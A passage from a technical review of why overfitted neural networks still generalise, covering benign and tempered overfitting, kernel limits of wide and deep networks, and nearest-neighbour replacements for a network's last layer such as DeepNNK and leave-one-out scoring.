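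Joshi and colleagues proved that both outcomes occur, depending on the loss. If the loss is the error to the power *p*, overfitting is tempered for 1 ≤ *p* < 2, meaning that the test loss stays within a constant factor of the loss caused by the noise alone, though this factor grows as 1/(2 − *p*). For *p* ≥ 2, the test loss tends to infinity as the number of examples grows. The counting argument suggests that this growth is slow under squared error, roughly logarithmic. Joining the dots is tempered under all these losses, because its predictions stay between two neighbouring labels. The smallest-weight network is also tempered under all of them if the inputs are evenly spaced, because a spike can then at most double the height.

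In classification only the sign of the output matters, so a high spike does little more damage than a low one. This is why Kornowski and colleagues found tempered overfitting for one-dimensional classification with similar networks. Joshi and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which networks trained by gradient descent also had spikes, so the spikes are not only a product of the idealisation. The harm comes from requiring an exact fit, since under mild assumptions a network that instead balances its training error against the size of its weights converges to the true function.

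### Infinitely wide and deep networks

For very wide networks, one can describe the result of gradient descent itself. The neural tangent kernel scores the similarity of two inputs by how similarly the network's output at each depends on the weights. If ∇*f*(*x*) lists how much the output at *x* changes per unit change in each weight, the kernel is

*K*(*x*, *x*′) = ∇*f*(*x*) · ∇*f*(*x*′).

When the kernel *K*(*x*, *x*′) is large, a training step that corrects the output at *x*′ also moves the output at *x*. The kernel changes during training in an ordinary network, but it stays fixed in an infinitely wide one with suitable starting weights. The infinitely wide network therefore learns no new features, and training gives the same predictions as a kernel method that uses *K*.

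In *Wide and Deep Neural Networks Achieve Optimality for Classification*, Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Uhler (2022) then let the number of layers go to infinity as well. They studied two-class problems whose inputs lie on the part of a sphere where all coordinates are non-negative. The outcome depends on the activation function φ, which each unit applies to its weighted sum. Three averages matter: *A* = E[φ(*Z*)], *A*′ = E[φ′(*Z*)] and *B*′ = E[φ′(*Z*)²], where *Z* is a standard normal random number and φ′ is the slope of φ.

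| Condition | Rule in the limit | Example of φ(*x*) |
|---|---|---|
| *A* = 0 and *A*′ = 0 | nearest neighbour | (*x*² − 1)/√2 |
| *A* = 0 and *A*′ ≠ 0 | vote weighted by a singular kernel | (*x*³ + (√6 − 3)*x*)/√12 |
| *A* ≠ 0 | majority vote of the whole training set (in every case solved so far) | ReLU |

The activation (*x*² − 1)/√2 gives an example of the nearest-neighbour case. Each layer squares the cosine of the angle between two inputs, so after *L* layers the kernel is proportional to the original cosine raised to the power 2^*L*. Suppose one training example has a cosine of 0.9 with the new input and another has 0.8. The first has 43 times the weight of the second after five layers and about 10⁵² times the weight after ten, so the closest example alone determines the label.

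A singular kernel becomes infinite as two inputs approach each other, like the weights 1/*r*^δ in the exact-fit rules of Belkin and colleagues. Here the weight grows as 1/*r*^α at small distances *r*, with

α = −2 log(*A*′²)/log(*B*′).

This exponent comes from how repeated layers change the similarity between two inputs. While the inputs are very similar, each layer multiplies the gap between their cosine and 1 by about *B*′. Once they are dissimilar, each further layer multiplies their similarity by about *A*′². A close pair takes more layers to separate, so it loses less similarity than a distant pair, and this advantage is a power of the distance. After many layers, every input is also far more similar to itself than to any other, so solving the kernel method's equations changes almost nothing and the prediction reduces to a weighted vote.

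The vote converges to the best possible classifier if α equals the dimension *d*, as with the Hilbert kernel rule. Radhakrishnan and colleagues give a suitable activation for every *d*. Their example for *d* = 2 (the surface of an ordinary sphere) is the cubic in the table, whose slope is φ′(*x*) = (3*x*² + √6 − 3)/√12. Since *Z*² averages 1 and *Z*⁴ averages 3,

- *A* = 0, because φ contains only odd powers of *x*;
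- *A*′ = (3 + √6 − 3)/√12 = 1/√2, so *A*′² = ½;
- *B*′ = (27 + 6(√6 − 3) + (√6 − 3)²)/12 = 24/12 = 2.

The exponent is therefore −2 log(½)/log 2 = 2, as required.

ReLU, the activation in most of the networks discussed here, gives the least useful rule. Its average *A* is about 0.40, and with enough layers its kernel assigns the same similarity to every pair of different inputs. Each training example then has an equal vote. If 60 training images show cats and 40 show trucks, the limiting classifier labels every new image a cat. At any finite depth the kernel method still reproduces all the training labels, even though its predictions for new images approach this majority vote as depth grows.

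The classification therefore cannot support the claim that ordinary deep networks are effectively nearest-neighbour rules. It shows that the choice of activation function can determine whether a network is local. Radhakrishnan and colleagues also note that the optimal networks are useless for predicting numbers, since their outputs shrink to zero almost everywhere and only the signs are informative. The optimality result applies in the limit of unlimited data, and singular kernels approach that limit at the logarithmic rate that Mitra and Sire found. Whether any network of finite width and depth has the same property remained open.

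### Smallest weights with several inputs

Nobody has extended Hanin's recipe to general data with several inputs, but there are error bounds, and exact solutions for a few arrangements of points. Li, Shi and Zhou (2026), in *Minimum-Norm Interpolation in Weighted Variation Spaces*, studied networks with one hidden layer and *d* inputs, trained on noiseless labels. Their measure of a network's size counts bends near the edge of the data region less than bends in the middle. If a network of bounded size can represent the target, the smallest network that fits the data has a typical error of at most a constant times *h*^(3/4), where *h* is the largest distance from any point in the region to its nearest training point. They also constructed targets for which the error is at least another constant times *h*^(3/4), provided that no training point lies too close to the edge.

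The distance to the nearest training point thus controls the worst-case error here too, and in high dimensions that distance shrinks slowly as points are added. Halving the bound means dividing *h* by about 2.5, which takes about 2.5 times as many points on a line and about 10,000 times as many in ten dimensions.

An exact solution in several dimensions looks less like a neighbour rule. In *When Diffusion Models Memorize*, Zeno, Manor and colleagues (2025) studied denoisers, which are networks that take a training example with random noise added and return the clean example. Image generators called diffusion models apply denoisers repeatedly to move a random starting point towards the output. The smallest-weight denoiser with one hidden layer is usually too hard to find, but it has an explicit formula if one training example is at the origin, the others lie in mutually perpendicular directions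 from it, and the network must return each training example for every input within a distance ρ of that example.

The mangoes U (0, 0), V (1, 0) and W (0, 1) have this arrangement. With ρ = 0.1, the denoiser treats colour and softness separately, mapping values below 0.1 to 0, values above 0.9 to 1, and values in between linearly from 0 to 1. Mango Q, at (0.9, 0.8), becomes (1, 0.875), and repeated application takes it to (1, 1). This point is the sum of V and W. It is not a training example, and it lies outside the hull of the three mangoes. The training example nearest to Q is V.

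Zeno and colleagues proved that in this arrangement the stable end points are all possible sums of training examples, which they call virtual training points. Twenty perpendicular examples and the origin give over a million virtual points. They also trained such denoisers on perpendicular data. When they applied one denoiser repeatedly, the process usually ended at a virtual point or elsewhere on the surface of the box spanned by these points, and only rarely at a training example. The network had combined parts of different examples, which neither copying the nearest example nor averaging several would do. Perpendicular data is a special case, although random points in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular to one another.

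With more layers, even the general character of the smallest-weight solution is hard to establish. El Harzli, Nam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sufficient Conditions for Stability of Minimum-Norm Interpolating Deep ReLU Networks* that two such solutions for almost identical datasets may have entirely different weights. They therefore asked only whether replacing one training example changes the predictions much. An algorithm is called stable if the change is small, and stability guarantees generalisation under mild assumptions. Nearest-neighbour methods are a classical example of stable algorithms.

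Their theorem covers two-class problems whose labels a network with bounded weights can fit. If the early layers are stable and the next layer passes on essentially a single direction of their output, the whole network is stable. Without such a layer, the network may be unstable, and they constructed an example in which the later layers destroy the stability of the early ones. The theorem assumes that the early layers are stable, so it shows how later layers can preserve generalisation but does not explain where generalisation comes from.

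### Noise in a fixed number of dimensions

The optimal exact-fit rules of Belkin and colleagues confine each wrong label to a region that becomes negligible as the data grow. Functions chosen for their smoothness cannot do this in general. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues, 2026) uses the Sobolev norm, which measures the size of a function and its derivatives. The paper proves that, with noisy labels and a fixed number of input variables, the smallest-norm function that fits every label keeps a positive excess error however large the training set becomes. The same holds for every exact-fit function whose norm is within a constant factor of the smallest, such as twice as large.

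The proof starts from the distance between neighbours, which is typically about *n*^(−1/*d*) for *n* random points in *d* dimensions. Placing a bump of about this width at each point fits all the labels, so the smallest function that fits them is no larger, by the same measure, than the sum of these bumps. This limit on its size means that a function that matches a wrong label cannot return to the true value over a much shorter distance than a bump would. It therefore stays wrong over a volume of about 1/*n* around each well-separated noisy point. A fixed share of the *n* points are of this kind, so the function is wrong over a fixed share of the input space.

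The theorem covers a limited range of smoothness, and the Sobolev norm does not measure the size of a network's weights. But the theorem agrees with what Joshi and colleagues found in one dimension and with results for kernels. Park, Blöbaum and Kasiviswanathan (2026) report in *Benign Overfitting of Two-Layer ReLU Networks in Fixed Dimension through Localized Initialization* that several classes of kernel, including some neural tangent kernels, are inconsistent when they fit noisy labels exactly in a fixed dimension.

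High dimension can remove the harm, but the known theorems require extremely high dimension. Karhadkar and colleagues report that the benign result of Kornowski and colleagues requires a dimension of at least about *n*² log *n*. For 50,000 training images, that is roughly 27 billion numbers per image, but a cropped CIFAR-10 image has only 2,352.

Park and colleagues also made overfitting benign, in any fixed dimension of two or more and with ordinary ReLU units, by changing the initial weights. A small share of the hidden units begin with ordinary random weights, and each of the others responds only within a tiny patch of the input sphere. As the dataset grows, the patches become much smaller than the distance between training examples, so no patch contains two examples.

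The ordinary units assign a similarity to each pair of training examples, and these similarities form a matrix *G*. The patches add only a constant *r* to each example's similarity to itself, so the combined matrix is a multiple of *G* + *rI*. Ridge regression, a classical method that allows some training error to obtain a smoother function, uses the matrix *G* + *rI*. The ordinary units therefore learn a smooth estimate, and the patches fit the remaining errors with narrow spikes. Park and colleagues proved that gradient descent with infinitely small steps reaches such a solution when the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere and the labels are bounded. The solution's excess error tends to zero as the number of examples grows.

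This resembles the patched vote described earlier, except that the smooth estimate replaces the vote and narrow spikes replace the isolated points. But standard networks do not start with units that respond only in tiny patches, so we can conclude little about them from the proof.

### Imitation and training

Since a large enough network can approximate almost any function, it can also approximate a neighbour rule. Álvarez-López, Liverani and Zuazua (2026), in *Constructive interpolation and generalization rates for neural ODEs*, showed how to build such an imitation from a neural differential equation. This kind of network treats an input as the starting position of a moving point. A layer of *p* ReLU units gives the point's velocity at each moment,

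d*x*/d*t* = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ · ReLU(*a*ᵢ · *x* + *b*ᵢ*t* + *c*ᵢ),

and its position at the end is the output. The term *b*ᵢ*t* makes the boundary at which each unit switches on move steadily through the space.

With 2*N* units, such a network can carry *N* training inputs exactly to their labels, provided that no two inputs are the same and no two labels are the same. With more units, it can squeeze whole regions into tiny balls, each around a chosen target. If the regions are cubes in a grid and each target is the average label in its cube, the network approximates a histogram estimator. If each region contains the points closer to one training example than to any other, and the target is that example's label, it approximates the nearest-neighbour rule. The flow is continuous and cannot jump at the borders between regions, so the construction leaves out a thin strip along each border, which narrows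 as the amount of data grows.

When the labels are noiseless and the target has smoothness α (at most 1), the networks that imitate the histogram and nearest-neighbour rules have the same error rates as the rules themselves. The mean squared error falls as *N*^(−2α/(2α+*d*)) for the histogram and as (log *N*/*N*)^(2α/*d*) for nearest neighbours. Nearest neighbours do better here because there is no noise to average away.

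However, the weights in these proofs are set directly from the data, without training. The number of units required also grows faster than any power of *N*. Álvarez-López and colleagues present the result as a guarantee of what is achievable. They then trained networks of this type with a standard optimiser. The table shows average test errors for networks with 512 units, on a smooth target and on a rougher one that takes the signed square root of each coordinate.

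| Target | Inputs | Training examples | Histogram | Nearest neighbour | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth | 3 | 500 | 0.502 | 0.0214 | 0.0201 |
| Rough | 3 | 500 | 0.922 | 0.0283 | 0.0000388 |
| Smooth | 8 | 5,000 | 0.242 | 0.0895 | 0.0272 |
| Rough | 8 | 5,000 | 0.998 | 0.140 | 0.00000729 |

The results fit the idea that training finds an imitation of the nearest-neighbour rule in only one row of the table, the smooth target with three inputs, where the network and the rule have almost the same error. On the rough target with eight inputs, the network's error is about 19,000 times smaller, so the two cannot be making the same predictions. Álvarez-López and colleagues suggest that the network uses the target's structure, in which each output coordinate depends on a single input coordinate. A neighbour rule that uses distance in all eight coordinates cannot do this. The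 theorem that a network can imitate a nearest-neighbour rule therefore does not explain why the trained network succeeded.

Training may also fail to find the smallest-weight solution. In linear regression, gradient descent converges to the exact fit with the smallest weights. *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent*, published in 2026, examines how far this holds for ReLU networks with one hidden layer and squared loss.

 

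*How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* reports that the match is exact when the training inputs are all perpendicular, but fails in an earlier counterexample with only three data points in three dimensions. The paper itself fully describes where gradient descent ends up when the data are high-dimensional and the network has one or two hidden units.

The size of the training steps also matters. Gradient descent with step size η can settle only where the training loss is fairly flat, with a curvature of at most 2/η in every direction. In *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality*, Liang, Qiao and colleagues (2025) proved that such flat solutions generalise in networks with one hidden layer, but can need far more data than solutions with small weights. In the worst case, their mean squared error falls no faster than *n*^(−2/(*d*+1)),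 so in ten dimensions halving the error can take 45 times as much data.

The cause is a kind of local fitting. In high dimension, a ReLU unit can easily separate a few training examples from all the rest. It can have large weights and barely affect the flatness of the loss, because it is off for nearly every example. In one simulation by Liang and colleagues, this local fitting made the predictions worse. Training with large steps produced many such units and a mean squared error of about 1.1, while a penalty on large weights reduced the error to about 0.055. Liang and colleagues also doubt that theories of exact fit apply to noisy problems in practice, since gradient descent takes many steps to fit noisy labels and engineers often stop earlier.

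The solved cases are all far from the small Inception network that Zhang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, and further still from the largest networks in use. Hanin's theorem comes closest to a neighbour rule, but it covers networks with one input and one hidden layer, whereas Inception has 2,352 inputs and many hidden layers. The tangent-kernel results do follow gradient descent, but they assume infinite width and a measure of similarity that training cannot improve, and ReLU networks become useless in their limit of infinite depth. Zeno and colleagues' results for perpendicular data allow several inputs, and the network already departs from the nearest-neighbour rule there. Nobody has derived the rule for a deep ReLU network of ordinary size trained on images in the ordinary way, so the evidence has to come from experiments on the trained network itself.

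## Can a network's last layer be replaced by interpolation among neighbours?

A direct way to compare a trained network with a neighbour rule is to replace the network's last layer with the rule and see whether the predictions change. In a typical classifier, the last layer is linear. It computes a weighted sum of the features for each class without looking up any training examples, and the network predicts the class with the highest sum. *DeepNNK* (Shekkizhar and Ortega, 2020) replaces this layer with an average over the labels of a few training examples. This follows a suggestion by Belkin and colleagues that networks interpolate in a transformed space, and that this could help explain why they generalise.

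### How DeepNNK chooses and weights neighbours

NNK stands for non-negative kernel regression, a method that Shekkizhar and Ortega (2019) introduced in *Graph Construction from Data using Non Negative Kernel regression (NNK Graphs)* as a way to link similar data points. DeepNNK applies it to a network's features. To classify a new image *x*:

1. Run *x* and all the training images through the trained network and record their features just before the last layer.
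2. Find the *k* training images whose features are most similar to those of *x*. Shekkizhar and Ortega measure similarity as *K* = ½(1 + cosine of the angle between the two feature vectors), which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for opposite directions.
3. Find the weights θ₁, …, θ_*k*, none of them negative, that minimise 1 − 2 Σᵢ θᵢ*K*(*x*ᵢ, *x*) + Σᵢⱼ θᵢθⱼ*K*(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ).
4. Drop every neighbour whose weight is zero.
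5. Divide the remaining weights by their sum, and use them to average the neighbours' labels. The class with the highest average wins.

The formula's second term favours neighbours that resemble *x*, and the third penalises putting weight on neighbours that resemble one another. For this measure of similarity, the whole expression equals half of (1 − Σθᵢ)² plus half the squared distance between the feature direction of *x* and the weighted sum of its neighbours' directions. The method therefore favours weights that add up to about 1 and mix the neighbours into something close to *x*, much as the weights 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 mixed three mangoes into mango P.

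Suppose that *x* has a similarity of 0.9 to one neighbour and 0.8 to another, and that the two neighbours have a similarity of 0.7 to each other. If both weights are positive, the minimum satisfies

θ₁ + 0.7θ₂ = 0.9 and 0.7θ₁ + θ₂ = 0.8,

which gives θ₁ = 2/3 and θ₂ = 1/3. If the first neighbour is a cat and the second a dog, the estimated probability of "cat" is 0.67. Now suppose that the neighbours have a similarity of 0.95 to each other. The same equations give 1.44 and −0.56, and the method does not allow negative weights. The second neighbour therefore gets zero and the first gets 0.9, which becomes 1 after division by the sum. The second image is so much like the first that it adds nothing useful to the mixture.

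The general condition follows from the same two equations. Let *s*₁ and *s*₂ be the similarities of the two neighbours to *x*, and *s*₁₂ their similarity to each other. The solution is

θ₁ = (*s*₁ − *s*₁₂*s*₂)/(1 − *s*₁₂²) and θ₂ = (*s*₂ − *s*₁₂*s*₁)/(1 − *s*₁₂²).

Both weights are positive exactly when

*s*₁₂ < *s*₁/*s*₂ < 1/*s*₁₂.

In the example, *s*₁/*s*₂ is 1.125. The upper limit is 1.43 when the neighbours' mutual similarity is 0.7 and 1.05 when it is 0.95, so the pair passes only at 0.7. Shekkizhar and Ortega gave the condition in this form in 2019. The DeepNNK paper prints the upper limit as 1/*s*₂, apparently by mistake. That limit only requires *s*₁ to be below 1, so it would keep both neighbours even at 0.95.

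With a Gaussian kernel, the condition defines a plane through each chosen neighbour, perpendicular to the line joining that neighbour to *x*. The method drops every point beyond that plane. In one dimension, this leaves at most one neighbour on each side of *x*. If *x* is at 0.5 and there are training points at 0.6 and 0.7, the method drops the point at 0.7.

Shekkizhar and Ortega treat the remaining neighbours as the corners of a data polytope around *x*. Simplicial interpolation also averages over corners, but it always needs one more corner than there are dimensions, which they consider impractical for the features of a neural network. In DeepNNK, the number of corners depends on how the nearby training examples are arranged. Both methods fit every training label, including wrong ones. DeepNNK does so because a training image has a similarity of 1 to itself and therefore gets all the weight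 when the method predicts its label.

### What the error bound guarantees

Shekkizhar and Ortega adapted the error bound for simplicial interpolation. Let δ be the diameter of the largest polytope and *k̄* the average number of neighbours that remain. As before, *V* is the label noise and *M* the probability of falling outside the hull. The smoothness constants *A*, α, *A*′ and α′ also carry over, but the hull and all distances now belong to the kernel's feature space. Their theorem puts the mean squared error of the estimated probability at no more than

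E[*M*] + *A*²E[δ^(2α)] + (2/(*k̄*+1))*A*′E[δ^α′] + (2/(*k̄*+1))*V*.

| Term | Source of the error | In simplicial interpolation |
|---|---|---|
| E[*M*] | points outside the hull, where the squared error can reach 1 | a quarter as large, because the rule answers one half there |
| *A*²E[δ^(2α)] | neighbours whose label probabilities differ from that of the new point | the same, with the diameter of a simplex |
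| (2/(*k̄*+1))*A*′E[δ^α′] | labels that are noisier at the neighbours than at the new point | the same, with *d* + 1 neighbours |
| (2/(*k̄*+1))*V* | noise that survives the averaging | 2*V*/(*d*+2) |

With ten neighbours the last term is 0.18*V*. A polytope with more corners averages away more noise, but it may also be wider, which would make its corners less informative about the new point.

The proof has two gaps. First, it assumes that the normalised weights are random, with every possible mixture of the neighbours equally likely. The theorem does not list this as a condition, and there is no proof that the weights from step 3 satisfy it. Second, the proof replaces the average of 2/(*k̂*+1), where *k̂* is the number of neighbours for a particular image, with 2/(*k̄*+1). That makes the bound too small whenever *k̂* varies. If half of all images have one neighbour and half have nine, the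 true average is 0.6, but the replacement, with *k̄* = 5, is 0.33.

The result for unlimited data is more reliable. As with simplicial interpolation, only the noise term remains. Shekkizhar and Ortega argue that the method then becomes the nearest-neighbour rule, which leaves an excess error of at most *V*. Noise in the new label adds another *V*, so the total squared error is at most twice the lowest possible, the counterpart of Cover and Hart's factor of two. This bound holds even without the questionable steps, because the squares of non-negative weights that sum to 1 never sum to more than 1.

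The method does not always become the nearest-neighbour rule. On a line with a Gaussian kernel, it keeps one neighbour on each side however dense the data become, and the weights approach those of linear interpolation between the two. The excess error is then 2*V*/3, the same as for simplicial interpolation in one dimension.

The guarantee is much weaker for classification. In the limit, the excess error rate is at most 2√*V*, which is 60 percentage points if one label in ten is wrong. Shekkizhar and Ortega call this bound weak and expect a much better one if the label probability stays away from one half.

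A more serious problem is that the bound treats the features as fixed in advance. Its proof needs the noise in the labels to be independent of the weights, but training fitted the features to those same labels, and may have moved an image of a cat mislabelled as a truck close to images of trucks. The bound also assumes that the label probability changes smoothly with the features. Averaging over neighbours should work if a network has such features, but we still need to explain why training produces them.

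### Accuracy without the last layer

Shekkizhar and Ortega tested the method on CIFAR-10 with three versions of a seven-layer network. The first had 32 channels (filter outputs) per convolutional layer and was trained with two standard aids to generalisation: flipping images from left to right and randomly switching off a tenth of the units. The second was under-sized, with 16 channels per layer and the same aids. The third had 32 channels per layer and no aids, so that it would overfit.

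In all three versions, DeepNNK made about as many test errors as the original network, and slightly fewer as *k* increased. A distance-weighted vote among all *k* neighbours got worse as *k* increased. This fits the purpose of step 4, because a larger *k* brings in more redundant neighbours, which DeepNNK drops but the vote includes. When applied to a Wide-ResNet, a much larger image network, DeepNNK classified 97.3% of the test images correctly, similar to the network's own accuracy.

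They also trained a linear support vector machine, which separates classes with flat boundaries, on the same features. It did worse in every version, and they concluded that it could not capture the complexity of the data. But the network's own last layer is also linear and uses the same features, so a linear rule with the network's accuracy must exist. The support vector machine did not find it, perhaps because they used the default settings.

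The neighbours can be useful in themselves. Some test images had several near-identical neighbours, which revealed duplicates in CIFAR-10. With the Wide-ResNet, adversarial images and images from a generative model had fewer neighbours on average than real photographs. Shekkizhar and Ortega conjecture that such images fall in regions where only a few training examples influence the network. The counts show that these images occupy unusual places in feature space, but not that the network's answer there depends on those few examples, because the method would return the same counts for any classifier placed on top of the same features.

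An earlier method, which Papernot and McDaniel (2018) presented in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, uses neighbours from every layer. Its main purpose is to warn users when the training data do not support a prediction:

1. In each layer, find the 75 training examples whose activations are most similar to those of the new input.
2. For each possible label, count the neighbours, over all layers, that have a different label. This count is the label's nonconformity.
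3. Compute the same count for a calibration set, 750 or 850 held-out examples with known labels.
4. Give each possible label a score, the share of calibration examples whose count is at least as high. Predict the label with the highest score, and report that score as the prediction's credibility.

With four layers there are 300 neighbours. If 280 of them are sevens, the label "7" has a nonconformity of 20. If 600 of the 750 calibration examples have a nonconformity of 20 or more, the credibility of "7" is 0.8.

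| Dataset | Network | Deep k-nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 99.2% | 99.1% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 90.6% | 90.9% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 93.4% | 93.6% |

Shekkizhar and Ortega say DeepNNK has an advantage over earlier methods because it doesn't reduce accuracy, but Papernot and McDaniel's method hardly reduced it either. Their method's credibility scores were below 10% on images that came from unfamiliar classes or had been rotated or otherwise transformed, while the networks' own confidence was between 20% and 50%. It also gave high credibility to some answers that the test set counted as errors, and in several of these cases the test set's label was wrong. Neighbours can help flag unfamiliar inputs and wrong labels whether or not the network itself consults them.

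How well nearest-neighbour voting replaces the rest of a network depends heavily on which layer supplies the features. Dong, Boström and colleagues (2025), in *Obtaining Example-Based Explanations from Deep Neural Networks*, took features from each of the 20 convolutional layers of ResNet18, a standard image network, and classified images by a vote among the nearest training examples. On handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, the vote often did better than the network, and the middle layers did best. On CIFAR-10, it matched the network at layers 16 and 19 but did much worse at layer 15. The choice of layer mattered more than *k*, the number of neighbours. The network evidently doesn't need informative neighbours at every stage, since its computation passes through layer 15 and still ends in the right answer. Ghosh, Harikumar and Rana (2025), in *Robust Nearest Neighbour Retrieval Using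 Targeted Manifold Manipulation*, complain that users of such methods still have to pick both the layer and the distance measure by hand.

### Why matching predictions do not identify the rule

Two classifiers can have the same accuracy but make different mistakes, so it helps to compare their individual predictions. Cohen, Giryes and Sapiro (2018), in *DNN or k-NN*, trained three kinds of network on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 classes). For each test image, they compared the network's answer with a vote among the 30 nearest training examples in the last feature space. The two agreed more often as training went on, and agreement approached 100% for the deepest network. They concluded that deep networks approximate a nearest-neighbour decision on their features.

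However, their experiment also included a support vector machine and logistic regression, another linear method, and both matched the network's predictions about as well. Neither uses neighbours when making a prediction. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020) tests another rule, which averages the training features of each class and gives a new image the class whose average is closest. As training progressed, the network's disagreement with this rule on test images tended to zero. For CIFAR-10, this rule needs ten stored points, while a nearest-neighbour rule needs 50,000.

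These agreements probably have a common cause. If the features of all cats lie close together and far from those of all trucks, almost any sensible rule will separate cats from trucks. The predictions agree because the features already separate the classes, so we can't infer from their agreement which rule the last layer follows. We know that it takes weighted sums because engineers built it that way.

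The rules make different predictions when the features are less tidy. In *GraphNNK*, Bolević, Brajović and colleagues (2026) replaced the last layer of a graph-classifying network with NNK and tested it on NCI1, a standard collection of molecules. With the version of the network that had done best on validation data, NNK beat the linear layer in every comparison, in one case raising accuracy from 77.9% to 82.7%. With the version from the end of training, NNK generally did worse than the linear layer. Bolević and colleagues attribute this to the quality of the features. Their test covers only one dataset, but accuracy could not have changed by almost five percentage points unless NNK and the linear layer made different predictions.

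Cohen and colleagues also trained networks on random labels. Once a network had memorised them, its predictions matched the 30-neighbour vote on the training images but no longer did so on test images. A milder mismatch appeared when they made networks overfit true labels. They read agreement with the neighbour vote on new data as a sign of generalisation. That seems right, but agreement may be a symptom of generalisation without explaining it. If networks always classified images by their neighbours in feature space, they should do so after memorising random labels too. The result fits better with the common-cause explanation, since random labels give the network no reason to place new images in tidy clusters. *Neural Network Memorization Dissection* (2019) also reports that networks can memorise the same data in many ways, whereas a nearest-neighbour model is fixed once the data and settings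 are chosen.

### The leave-one-out score

Shekkizhar and Ortega's case that DeepNNK helps to explain generalisation rests mostly on another measurement, the leave-one-out error. They predict each training example from its neighbours, leaving out the example itself, and count the errors. This requires no test set. A network's last layer can't provide the same measurement without retraining, because the left-out example has already affected the weights.

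Shekkizhar and Ortega give a theorem that connects this score with the error on new data. They adapted it from a 1979 result by Devroye and Wagner for ordinary neighbour votes. With *N* training examples, the probability that the two errors differ by more than ε is at most

2e^(−*N*ε²/18) + 6e^(−*N*ε³/(108*k̄*(2+γ))),

where γ is the largest number of points that can share the same nearest neighbour. The bound tends to zero as *N* grows, but very slowly. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and a difference of five percentage points, it is about 5.9 even if *k̄* and γ are both 1, the lowest values possible. A bound above 1 on a probability says nothing. To bring it down to 0.05 would take over 12 million images, and many more with realistic values. Shekkizhar and Ortega themselves say that γ makes the bound hard to compute in practice.

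The experimental evidence is stronger. In the three CIFAR-10 networks, the leave-one-out error was a better guide to generalisation than the training error, which falls even when a network is only memorising. Shekkizhar and Ortega propose that a network is overfitting if its leave-one-out error is well above its training error, underfitting if it is below, and good if the two agree. The leave-one-out predictions varied least among neighbouring examples in the network with the aids to generalisation, but the three networks differed only slightly in this variation and in test error.

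Bonet, Ortega and colleagues (2021), in *Channel-Wise Early Stopping without a Validation Set via NNK Polytope Interpolation*, used the DeepNNK score to decide when to stop training. Engineers usually set aside some labelled examples, the validation set, and stop when the error on them no longer improves. Bonet and colleagues concede that the score estimates generalisation less accurately than a validation set does, partly because similarities computed over so many features are unreliable. They therefore computed a separate leave-one-out error for each channel of the layer before the last. They froze a channel's weights when its error had not improved for 20 rounds of training, and stopped training once every channel was frozen.

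They tested this on two CIFAR-10 classes, planes and ships, using a network with five channels per layer. Without aids to generalisation, most channels reached their lowest leave-one-out error at about the point where test loss was lowest. With the aids, both the channel errors and the test results kept improving. Stopping training with either the original score or the channel-wise one gave higher test accuracy than the validation method, including with only 1,000 labelled images. However, the validation method set aside a fifth of the labels, so the other networks had 25% more examples to learn from. The higher accuracy may come from this extra data as much as from a better stopping point. The practical advantage remains, but it is weaker evidence that the score measures generalisation.

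The same experiments give another reason not to equate the network with a version that interpolates among neighbours. When Bonet and colleagues switched off all but one channel, the network's last layer classified poorly, while interpolation within that channel did much better. The channel contained information about the classes that interpolation could recover but the last layer did not use in the same way.

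A basic problem with the score is that it leaves an example out of the average but not out of the training that produced the features. If the network learned to place an odd-looking truck among other trucks because it was labelled "truck", the truck's neighbours will still predict its label correctly when it is left out of the average. The neighbours of an equally odd truck that the network had never seen might not.

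The random-label experiment by Cohen and colleagues suggests that a network can meet Shekkizhar and Ortega's criterion for a good model and still only guess on new images. After the network had memorised every random label, the 30-neighbour vote on the training images came close to the network's own output. Most of the 30 neighbours of a training image must therefore have shared its random label, so leaving out the image itself would barely change the vote. The leave-one-out error and the training error would both be close to zero, and the network would meet the criterion. Shekkizhar and Ortega's three networks all learned from true labels, so their experiments do not cover this case.

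The problem disappears if the features do not depend on the training labels. Bachmann, Hofmann and Lucchi (2022), in *Generalization Through The Lens Of Leave-One-Out Error*, studied the tangent-kernel method that describes infinitely wide networks, in which training cannot change the similarities. For such methods one can compute the leave-one-out error exactly without retraining. If *f*(*x*ᵢ) is the prediction at a training example with label *y*ᵢ, the prediction error after removing that example is

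(*y*ᵢ − *f*(*x*ᵢ))/(1 − *A*ᵢᵢ),

where *A*ᵢᵢ is the share of its own label that enters its prediction. (For an exact fit this becomes zero divided by zero, and Bachmann and colleagues derived a separate formula.) With 20,000 images from MNIST or CIFAR-10, the result almost coincided with the test error, even as they replaced more and more of the training labels with random ones. In that experiment they scored the predictions against the true labels.

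Bachmann and colleagues warn that features learned from the data could make the score too optimistic. They tested networks with features learned from ImageNet, a much larger image collection, retraining only the last layer on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. For comparison, they did the same with networks whose other layers kept their random starting weights.

| Network | Test accuracy, ImageNet features | Leave-one-out accuracy | Test accuracy, random features | Leave-one-out accuracy |
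|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 67.2% | 67.5% | 37.7% | 37.1% |
| AlexNet | 57.6% | 58.2% | 24.2% | 23.7% |
| VGG16 | 56.6% | 56.8% | 29.3% | 29.2% |
| DenseNet161 | 72.5% | 71.3% | 51.7% | 49.9% |

The scores match test accuracy closely, but the features were learned from ImageNet, not from the left-out CIFAR-10 images. The test therefore supports the score when the left-out example had no part in shaping the features. It leaves open how far the score can be trusted in DeepNNK, where the example did help shape them. Retraining the whole network without each left-out example would settle the question, but doing so for thousands of images would take a lot of compute.

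Accuracy depended heavily on the features, as in the kernel experiments of Zhang and colleagues. With the same fitting method and number of images, ResNet18 classified 67% of the test images correctly using features learned from ImageNet and 38% using random features.

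## Where does the distance that makes neighbours informative come from?

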